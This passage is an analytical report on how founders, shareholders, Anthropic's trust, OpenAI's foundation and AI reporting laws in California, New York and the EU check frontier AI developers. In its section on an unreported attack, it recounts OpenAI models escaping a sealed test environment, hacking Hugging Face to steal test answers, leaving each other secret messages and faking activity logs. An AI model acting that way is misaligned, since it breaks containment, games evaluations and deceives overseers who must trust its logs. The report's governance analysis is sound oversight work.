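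The state's power over Alibaba's affiliates does not depend on either arrangement. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. The state therefore passes the use test as a check on large Chinese technology companies. It is much harder to predict whether the state would step in over the safety of a model, and on what grounds.

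### For and against founder control

Companies with founder control defend it as a way to plan for the long term. Meta's board argues that the share structure lets it concentrate on the company's mission, and cites studies in which such structures did not hurt performance. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that technology companies that listed with several classes of share since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). This difference may arise because founders of the most promising start-ups are the ones who can insist on extra votes, and share prices do not measure safety.

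The more important argument here is that safety costs money and shareholders may not want to pay for it. Suppose a chief executive wants to hold back a profitable model for six months. An investment fund that objected could campaign to replace the directors at Microsoft, but the same campaign would fail at Meta. Anthropic's founders control a special share that carries just over half the votes on most matters. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that the company uses this argument to justify insulating its safety mission from the market.

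However, the same insulation protects whatever else the founder wants to do. According to the shareholders who proposed equal voting rights in 2026, Meta's market value fell by $214 billion in October 2025 after investors became alarmed by its AI spending. No shareholder vote could have made Zuckerberg spend less. He could also protect a large safety budget from shareholders, or eliminate it. Because the outcome depends on the founder's intentions, which an assessor has to set aside when looking for checks, founder control should count as the loss of a check, even at a company whose founder is currently more cautious than its investors.

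### What shareholders have managed to change

Shareholders elect directors, approve major transactions, and vote on shareholder proposals, but they do not vote on whether to train or release a model. Shareholder proposals are usually requests that the board can refuse even if they pass.

In 2026 shareholders voted on two proposals about AI at Meta and four at Alphabet. All six failed, as did a proposal at each company to give every share one vote. The Meta vote counts come from Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), and the Alphabet vote counts come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a securities-filings data vendor. The last column shows estimated support among shareholders other than the holders of ten-vote shares, who are all assumed to have voted with the board.

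| Company and proposal | For (millions) | Against (millions) | Support | Support without ten-vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: report on AI data use | 504 | 4,447 | 10.1% | 33% |
| Meta: data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 328 | 4,629 | 6.6% | 21% |
| Meta: one vote per share | 1,313 | 3,648 | 26.4% | 85% |
| Alphabet: report on AI data use | 1,511 | 10,807 | 12.2% | 38% |
| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | 1,146 | 11,180 | 9.3% | 29% |
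| Alphabet: AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 461 | 11,863 | 3.7% | 12% |
| Alphabet: report on water use and AI | 185 | 12,131 | 1.5% | 5% |
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 3,847 | 8,503 | 31.1% | 96% |

The founders' votes defeated the proposals on equal voting, which most other shareholders seem to have supported, but the AI proposals would have failed even without those votes. On this evidence, removing the founders' extra votes would not have given control to shareholders keen to restrain AI development. The AI proposals were also modest. Five of the six asked for a report or an assessment, and the sixth, which would have changed the formal duties of Alphabet's board on AI oversight, got less than 4% of the vote.

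The estimates are rough because neither company publishes voting results by share class. The Illinois State Treasurer (2026) urged Meta's shareholders to vote for a proposal that would have required Meta to do so. The proposal also failed, with 20% support.

A shareholder proposal can have an effect without passing. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits the proposal on AI oversight with influencing Alphabet, because the company created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025 and the board then cited that committee when opposing the proposal. The timing alone doesn't show that shareholders caused the change, and a new committee of the same board is a small concession.

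Investors have had more success outside these votes. In 2013 ValueAct, a fund with less than 1% of Microsoft, pressed the company for changes. Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, announced his retirement that August, and the company offered ValueAct a board seat a week later. The fund's complaint was about business performance, and Ballmer was also under pressure from the board. At SpaceX, by contrast, the California pension fund CalPERS and two New York officials objected to Musk's powers before the company published its prospectus, which still contained every provision they had criticised.

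Where a founder controls the vote, the courts offer shareholders a more promising way to constrain the founder. In 2016 Meta, then called Facebook, planned to issue non-voting shares so that Zuckerberg could give away most of his stock and keep control. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in September 2017, days before he was due to testify. In November 2025 Zuckerberg and other Meta directors agreed to a $190 million settlement of a shareholder lawsuit over privacy. Both cases had consequences for a founder whom shareholders could not vote out, though neither concerned the safety of an AI model.

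Shareholders' ability to sue on a company's behalf depends on where the company is incorporated. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, which since 2025 has let listed companies block such suits by shareholders who hold less than a minimum stake. Companies can set that minimum at up to 3% of the shares, which would be worth $30 billion at a company worth $1 trillion.

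## Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation as checks on management

Microsoft's shareholders elect all of its directors. At Anthropic, the general shareholder vote fills three of the seven board seats, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses the other four directors. At OpenAI, the general shareholder vote fills no seats, and the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, chooses every director.

Anthropic presents its trust as a remedy for a weakness of public benefit corporations, whose directors are accountable only to shareholders. If trustees with no financial stake in the company choose most of the directors, those directors also answer to the trustees.

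### Shares that carry votes but no money

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 and announced the close of the offering on the 20th (Anthropic, 2026). The company has five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public, as Lichtenberg reported. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), a draft prospectus dated 17 November, describes the classes as follows.

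| Class | Holder | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary investors | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board, but has no general vote | No |
| F | A company organised by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, in a single share | No |
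| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Anthropic's trust elects four directors, and shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. The founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of that vote, so the other shareholders could not win any of the three seats even if they all voted together. The founders keep their 50.1% however many shares Anthropic sells, whereas new share issues would dilute Zuckerberg's votes at Meta.

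The trust gained the right to four seats in February 2026, before the founders had their special share. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve the founders' voting control. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) points out that the listing added to the founders' power without removing the trust's majority.

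OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. It later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it to reconsider. In October 2025 it adopted a structure that keeps the non-profit in control. The terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and Delaware's statement of no objection, which the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises.

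The foundation owns about 26% of the company's equity, but its control comes from separate Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. (Anthropic's Class N shares have no vote.) The foundation can also remove directors, but neither document describes that power as "sole", so an assessor should check the company's charter for anyone else who can remove them.

The New York Times put the assets of OpenAI's foundation at $167 billion in December 2026, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Most of that wealth is OpenAI stock, so a decision that hurts the business also reduces the charity's assets. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake in the company they oversee.

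### Who picks the overseers

The trust has five positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewal. Zinner reports that the existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after giving notice to the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. Shareholders have no vote on appointments.

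Management still has some influence. The founders helped select the first trustees, and Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company, and Anthropic is using its exemption from Nasdaq's independence rules to seat her. Advance notice gives her time to argue against a candidate, but not a veto.

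In January 2026, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined Anthropic's trust, and two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, left (Anthropic, 2026). Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, has also joined. Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health, chairs the trust.

An assessor should also count the occupied seats on the company's board. When Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, became a director, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now formed a majority. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four board seats was empty by 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust (Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and former White House official Chris Liddell) and three chosen by shareholders. The charter in force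 at the time let the chief executive break ties, so Dario Amodei could have decided any vote in which the two groups opposed each other. Anthropic has since replaced that charter, and an assessor should find out whether the tie-break survived. One of the trust's four seats also requires an additional approval, so an assessor should check who gives it.

OpenAI's foundation and company boards have nearly the same members. Until September 2026, Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Chief executive Sam Altman sits on both boards, so he belongs to the body that can remove him.

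The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to reduce the overlap between the two boards. In July 2026 it appointed David Vélez, CEO of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, CEO of the bank BNY, as directors, but they joined both boards (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners critical of the restructuring, noted that OpenAI's website profiles both men's companies as customers.

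In September, Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board but not the company's, where he is a non-voting observer. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that he also joined the safety committee. Christiano is a prominent safety researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021 and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. On joining the foundation, he wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, which suggests that he is not an ally of management.

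Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's condition that at least two foundation directors stay off the company's board. California requires at least one "current" foundation director besides Kolter to serve only on the foundation's board. Read strictly, that means someone who was already a director in October 2025, and Christiano was not.

Anthropic's trust does better than OpenAI's foundation on the independence test. The trust's members are not directors of the company and have no financial stake in it. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's board, so to check the company they would have to overrule their own board's decisions.

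### How either body could stop a release

Anthropic's trust has no authority over daily management. If the trustees learned that the chief executive was about to release a model they considered dangerous, they could try to persuade the directors they had chosen and, if that failed, replace those directors. The new directors would then have to outvote the rest of the board to order management to stop the release or to dismiss the chief executive. The model could be released before this process was complete.

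The decision may not even reach the board. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for management to defer to the board. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the trust. They are better placed than the trustees to object in time, but the trust's power to elect directors does not oblige management to show the trustees its test results.

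OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release directly, and under the California memorandum it can do so even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. A contract between the foundation and the company is supposed to give the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security.

Altman's authority to approve releases is compatible with this if he decides first and the committee can then overrule him. The strength of the check depends on whether the contract requires the committee to approve a release or lets the release go ahead unless the committee intervenes. In the second case, management gains by telling the committee late. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security decision, so the committee's result on the trigger test is uncertain.

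The committee's right to information is also limited, because Kolter's access to board meetings and directors' papers only helps if management keeps the directors informed. After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, it emerged that OpenAI's staff had noticed odd behaviour by the models as early as May. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anybody had told the committee about the earlier failures to contain the models. The models were still in testing, and the memorandum is much more explicit about the committee's power over releases than over training or internal use.

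There is also no public evidence that the committee has its own staff to look for problems, and its members are part-time. The company must give the foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board makes the final decision if they disagree about the amount. The foundation therefore seems to have barely used this right. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the non-profit a "grantmaking organization".

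The two companies' directors also work under different rules. Suppose that delaying a model for three months would make it safer but cost $5 billion. Anthropic's directors may weigh the money against the public benefit. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This restriction is one of the strongest terms that the attorneys general obtained, but it leaves room for a director to argue that the $5 billion would itself serve the mission by paying for research.

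### Who can abolish them

Commentators disagree about who can overrule or end Anthropic's trust, partly because they have described different documents. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's legal designers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described an override by a supermajority of shareholders, with a threshold that would rise over time. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an automated summary of an earlier charter, gives two later routes to an override: 75% of the voting common stock held by the founders, or 85% of all voting power. If the summary is right, the founders could once have rewritten the trust's powers without anyone else's consent.

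In June 2026, Fortune (2026) covered a paper that found a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. But as of October, the charter itself contained no such override, according to loops. Converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the consent of the trust and of large majorities of other shareholders. Any provision for overriding the trustees would have to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

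The listing changed the terms again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. This would help explain the Class E share, which gives employees no money and a vote on only a few matters. It would also move the power to override the trust from investors to insiders. An assessor should use the final prospectus (Form 424B4) and the charter filed with it to find the exact percentages and whether the trustees must consent, and disregard figures that predate the listing.

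If Mowshowitz is right, the trust's durability depends heavily on Anthropic's staff. Employees outside management might refuse to help founders who had abandoned the company's mission. But they work for those founders, many own stock, and most have never met the trustees, so they would not be neutral in a dispute between the trustees and popular founders.

OpenAI's foundation must approve any change to the company's stated mission, any sale of the whole company, and any new class of shares with a vote on directors, apart from some exceptions for one class. It can also give up its Class N shares if its own board decides to. Before the foundation agrees to a change of control or a reduction in its rights, it must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

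The change requires notice to the attorney general but not the attorney general's consent. The attorney general can, however, hire experts at the foundation's expense to examine the change, and can take a dispute under the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. OpenAI's override threshold is therefore a decision by the foundation's board, most of whose members also sit on the company's board, and a choice by the attorney general not to contest it. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain knew of no amendment to the company's charter since the restructuring.

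### When the overseers have acted

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had full formal power to do so, because the non-profit controlled the business and no investor could outvote or replace its directors.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Investors also pressed for his reinstatement, and he returned four days after his dismissal. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. An independent review later found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety, although the details remain in dispute.

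OpenAI's board had real authority, since Altman did lose his job, but it had no way to enforce the decision. The staff could leave and take most of the company's value with them, so insisting on his removal would have left the directors in charge of a company with little value. In terms of the consequence test, Altman's supporters lost very little by defying the board.

However, the directors had used their greatest power, dismissing the chief executive, and barely explained why. Delaying one model by a month would affect staff much less, since they would keep their leader and their shares. OpenAI's safety committee may therefore be able to delay a model when a dismissal would fail.

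There is now some evidence that it has done so. Kolter would not discuss the committee's record in November 2025, but in May 2026 he had to answer questions under oath at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*. He testified that the committee had formally requested a delay to models twice, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that there had been no pushback. This moves the committee's result on the use test from unknown to a partial pass. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which models were involved, how long they were delayed or what the delays cost. The lack of pushback might mean either that management respected the committee or that it didn't much mind waiting.

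There is less evidence that Anthropic's trust has acted as a check on management. According to an unconfirmed claim, trustees encouraged the company to limit the release of its Mythos model. Even if this is true, encouragement is weaker than a veto, and Anthropic may have wanted a limited release anyway. The claim would count as evidence that the trust had used its power only if a named trustee supported it, or if minutes or a draft plan showed that management had intended a wider launch.

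The events of 2023 at OpenAI are a worse precedent for Anthropic's trust than for OpenAI's present committee, because the trust's main power is choosing and removing people at the top, and that power failed at OpenAI. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, staff could also join the founders and lawfully overrule the trust.

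### Who can go to court

A public benefit corporation's duty to balance profit against its purpose constrains management only if someone can enforce it. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, only shareholders can sue over that duty. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth.

Anthropic's listing has greatly increased the number of people who could sue. A funding round in May 2026 valued the company at $965 billion, so a 2% stake was worth about $19 billion. At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, about 22,500 shares, worth about $2 million, would be enough to sue. OpenAI is still private. Not For Private Gain put the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September, which implies that 2% of the company is worth about $15 billion. Very few investors own that much, and those who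 do have little reason to sue to make the company pursue less profit.

Plaintiffs who qualify still face a difficult case. Under Delaware law, directors have met the duty if their decision was informed and disinterested, and if some person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. A board that commissioned a safety report, discussed it and released the model anyway would probably win. People whom the model might harm cannot sue under this duty unless they also own the shares.

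Because a charity controls OpenAI, two state attorneys general can also enforce its mission. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of the state's non-profits, and in OpenAI's case the beneficiaries are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state. Either could act against foundation directors who neglected the mission, and neither would need to own shares to do so. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general has an equivalent role there.

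Elon Musk sued to enforce OpenAI's original purpose. He had co-founded and funded the non-profit, but by then he also owned a competitor, xAI. In March 2025 the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to block the restructuring before trial. The case went to trial in 2026 but did not undo the restructuring, and the October 2025 terms were still in force that September. Because the case concerned promises OpenAI made as a charity, it is not a precedent on how a public benefit corporation must balance its duties. The most useful result for an assessor is the sworn testimony from Kolter and Taylor, which OpenAI had not volunteered.

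### The arguments over each design

The case for Anthropic's trust is that its trustees own no shares in the company and choose their own successors, and that the founders cannot elect a majority of the board. The paper covered by Fortune judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, but not a resolution of the tension between mission and money. Defenders can add that the founders' share stops investors from using the other three seats to press for faster growth.

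Mowshowitz objects that the trust looks designed for good governance in general, not for AI safety. Anthropic describes the trustees as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. But a central banker, a judge and a global health leader would be more likely to notice that a company is badly run than that a model's safety tests are flawed. They could hire experts. The more serious problem is that the founders run the company, hold most of the general vote and may be able to overrule the trust with their employees' support. While the founders remain, the trust mainly checks decisions that divide them or worry the staff.

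The best argument for OpenAI's structure is that it gives a named committee power over a specific decision, with two state attorneys general monitoring. One of them, Kathy Jennings of Delaware, said the terms require "primacy for safety and security". Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring, but its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to the charity's mission.

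The critic Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony is a partial answer. The non-profit law scholar Ellen Aprill raised an objection that is harder to answer. She said that directors who sit on both boards may find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The annual training on directors' duties that the memorandum requires seems unlikely to prevent this.

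OpenAI's committee is better equipped to stop a single dangerous release. Anthropic's trust is better suited to correcting a board that has gradually stopped caring about the mission, provided that the founders and employees let it.

Both judgements could change. The founders' special share disappears once most of them have left, according to KSL, and the trust would then dominate the board. OpenAI's foundation faces pressure sooner, because the company may list its shares in 2027. One critic told Fortune that if the structure depressed the share price, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

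## Checking legal reporting duties and their enforcement

Laws should do better than a company's own bodies on the tests of independence and durability. Founders can outvote shareholders, and staff may be able to overpower trustees, but neither group can repeal a statute. However, the laws written specifically for frontier AI mostly require developers to produce documents, publish some and send the rest to an authority. An assessor has to find out what the authority can do with those documents and whether it has done anything yet.

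For each law, it helps to record who it covers, what the developer must publish, what it must report only to an authority and by when, who enforces the law, and the maximum penalty. The final legal text is the best source, because legislators in California and New York changed their bills substantially late in the process and many summaries describe earlier versions.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act |
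|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties on new models from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| **Who** | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million of annual revenue | Developers above similar thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk" (presumed above 10^25 operations) |
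| **Public** | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Summary of training data |
| **Authority only** | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports and other filings | Technical documentation, risk assessments and incident reports |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", which the Code of Practice turns into 2 to 15 days |
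| **Enforcer** | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, this made California the first state with a statute specifically on frontier AI safety. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, provides the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

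The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A large frontier developer must:

- publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds the company uses, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally.
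- review the framework every year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.
- publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model, with summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The default is every three months, but the developer can specify another "reasonable schedule" itself.
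- report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it.
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.

Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties under SB 53. They must publish a basic report with each model, report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But the clause that sets the $1 million penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up that trained an extremely capable model before it had much revenue would therefore have these duties but face no fine for breaching them.

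Outsiders will see only part of what developers produce. Companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and keep the originals for five years. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on incidents, without naming companies. The first report should at least show whether any developer has reported an incident.

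SB 53 gives nobody the power to block any of the five decisions that matter most. A developer can train a model, use it internally and release it without permission, as long as it completes the required paperwork and follows its own framework. It can also change the framework and explain the change up to 30 days later. When a developer supplies the government, the law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

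SB 1047, an earlier bill by state senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, would have gone further. It would have required annual outside audits and a kill switch, Mission Local reports, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Legislators then weakened SB 53 before passing it. The amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Wiener told a hearing that the attorney general would also lose the authority to issue regulations, according to a CalMatters transcript. Instead, the Department of Technology recommends updates to the law's definitions each year, and the legislature has to act on them.

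### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amendments that replaced most of the text with duties modelled on California's. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

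The amended act is still stricter than SB 53 in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules, which would let the state close a gap in the reporting duties without waiting for the legislature. But the act does not take effect until January 2027, so it cannot have constrained anyone in 2026.

Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that all three state laws use the same definition of a critical safety incident. An event that falls outside the definition in one law therefore falls outside it in all three, so the additional laws don't help catch it.

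### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. They all must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will, so the Commission can hear about a model while it is still in training.

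The duties are broad, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes in detail how to meet them, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and other companies signed all three. xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of them, citing legal uncertainty. Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the Commission's original list of signatories in August 2025, though the list may have changed since then.

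A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does, but must find its own way to show it has met them. Companies that signed the safety chapter promise to give the AI Office their unredacted safety framework, and a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

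Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Its AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that breaks the rules, gives misleading answers or refuses access. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

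In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. The proposal did not change the August 2026 date for enforcing the model duties, so reports that the EU has "delayed the AI Act" do not mean that frontier developers are free of it.

On paper, the AI Act passes the authority test for releases in Europe, unlike any of the American state laws. It also passes the information test, because the AI Office does not have to rely on what a company volunteers. Whether it passes the test on use is unknown. No fine under the model rules is publicly known, but four months is a short time for a regulator to open and finish a case.

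### Attempts to override the state laws

Whether the state laws last depends on the federal government, because Congress can override them by passing a federal law, which is called pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous.

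An executive order cannot repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The White House accord doesn't override them either, because it is a set of voluntary pledges. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes growing tension between the federal preference for self-regulation and California, which enacted two AI auditing laws in 2026.

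Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer may then follow the federal standard instead, but breaking it counts as a violation of SB 53. California could therefore enforce federal guidance even if that guidance carried no penalty of its own.

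The bills now before Congress could strengthen or weaken the constraints on developers. An assessor should first look for a pre-emption clause in each, because a federal act that imposed light duties and broadly pre-empted state law would leave developers less constrained than they are today.

### An attack that nobody had to report

The first serious test of the reporting laws came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had confined two models, one of them unreleased, to a sealed environment to test their hacking skills. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

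Arnold and Llerena wrote that month that they doubted OpenAI had any legal duty to report it. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, and none had occurred. These three are death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, death or injury after a developer loses control of one, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

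The fourth kind requires no injury but has three conditions. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, it must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and the way it does so must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena found the first condition uncertain, since the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task. They thought the second was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing for hacking ability and not for an attack on a real company, and considered the third the hardest to satisfy.

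At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Later that month, a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the models had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faked logs look much more like deception of the developer than anything public in July. The condition on catastrophic risk would still be open to argument, but Snow's answer should not settle whether SB 53 covers such an event.

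The case shows a problem with the reporting trigger. A developer has to decide whether an event qualifies before the state knows about it, and the facts needed to decide are inside the company. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to produce such information, so the law should not require anyone to have it beforehand. They would require a report when an event is unexpected, shows advanced capabilities in a dangerous field, or reveals a security failure.

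Even when an incident qualifies, the report may contain little. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. California would not have learned from these details how hard the test environment was to escape or how long OpenAI took to notice.

Signatories to the European Code of Practice have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including a cyberattack, and OpenAI signed the chapter containing this duty. The duty could cover the Hugging Face attack, since it does not require deaths or a billion dollars of damage. It is less clear how it applies to the unreleased model, and the Commission could not fine anyone for failing to report in July 2026 because its power to do so began on 2 August.

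In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI had once opposed the law and was the first major developer to request changes. The extension would cover only conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information, as in the Hugging Face attack. A model that deceived its own developer without reaching another company would not clearly be covered. A public request for regulation is also easy to make, so it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would comply when compliance was burdensome.

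### Enforcement so far

Complaints, investigations, subpoenas and penalties are different kinds of evidence. Anyone can file a complaint. An investigation shows that officials think there may be something to find, and a subpoena legally compels the company to answer. Only a penalty, or a change the company makes to avoid one, can show that the law had consequences for the company. By early December 2026, there was plenty of public evidence of complaints, investigations and subpoenas against frontier developers, but no publicly known penalty under SB 53.

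The first known complaint under SB 53 came in February 2026 from the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards at that risk level against the model acting deceptively or escaping control, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI said the safeguards applied only when a model with high cyber capability could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release.

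The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public decision has followed. This does not clear the developer, because prosecutors drop or delay cases for many reasons, including a shortage of staff. But ten months without a visible result gives other developers little reason to fear a similar complaint.

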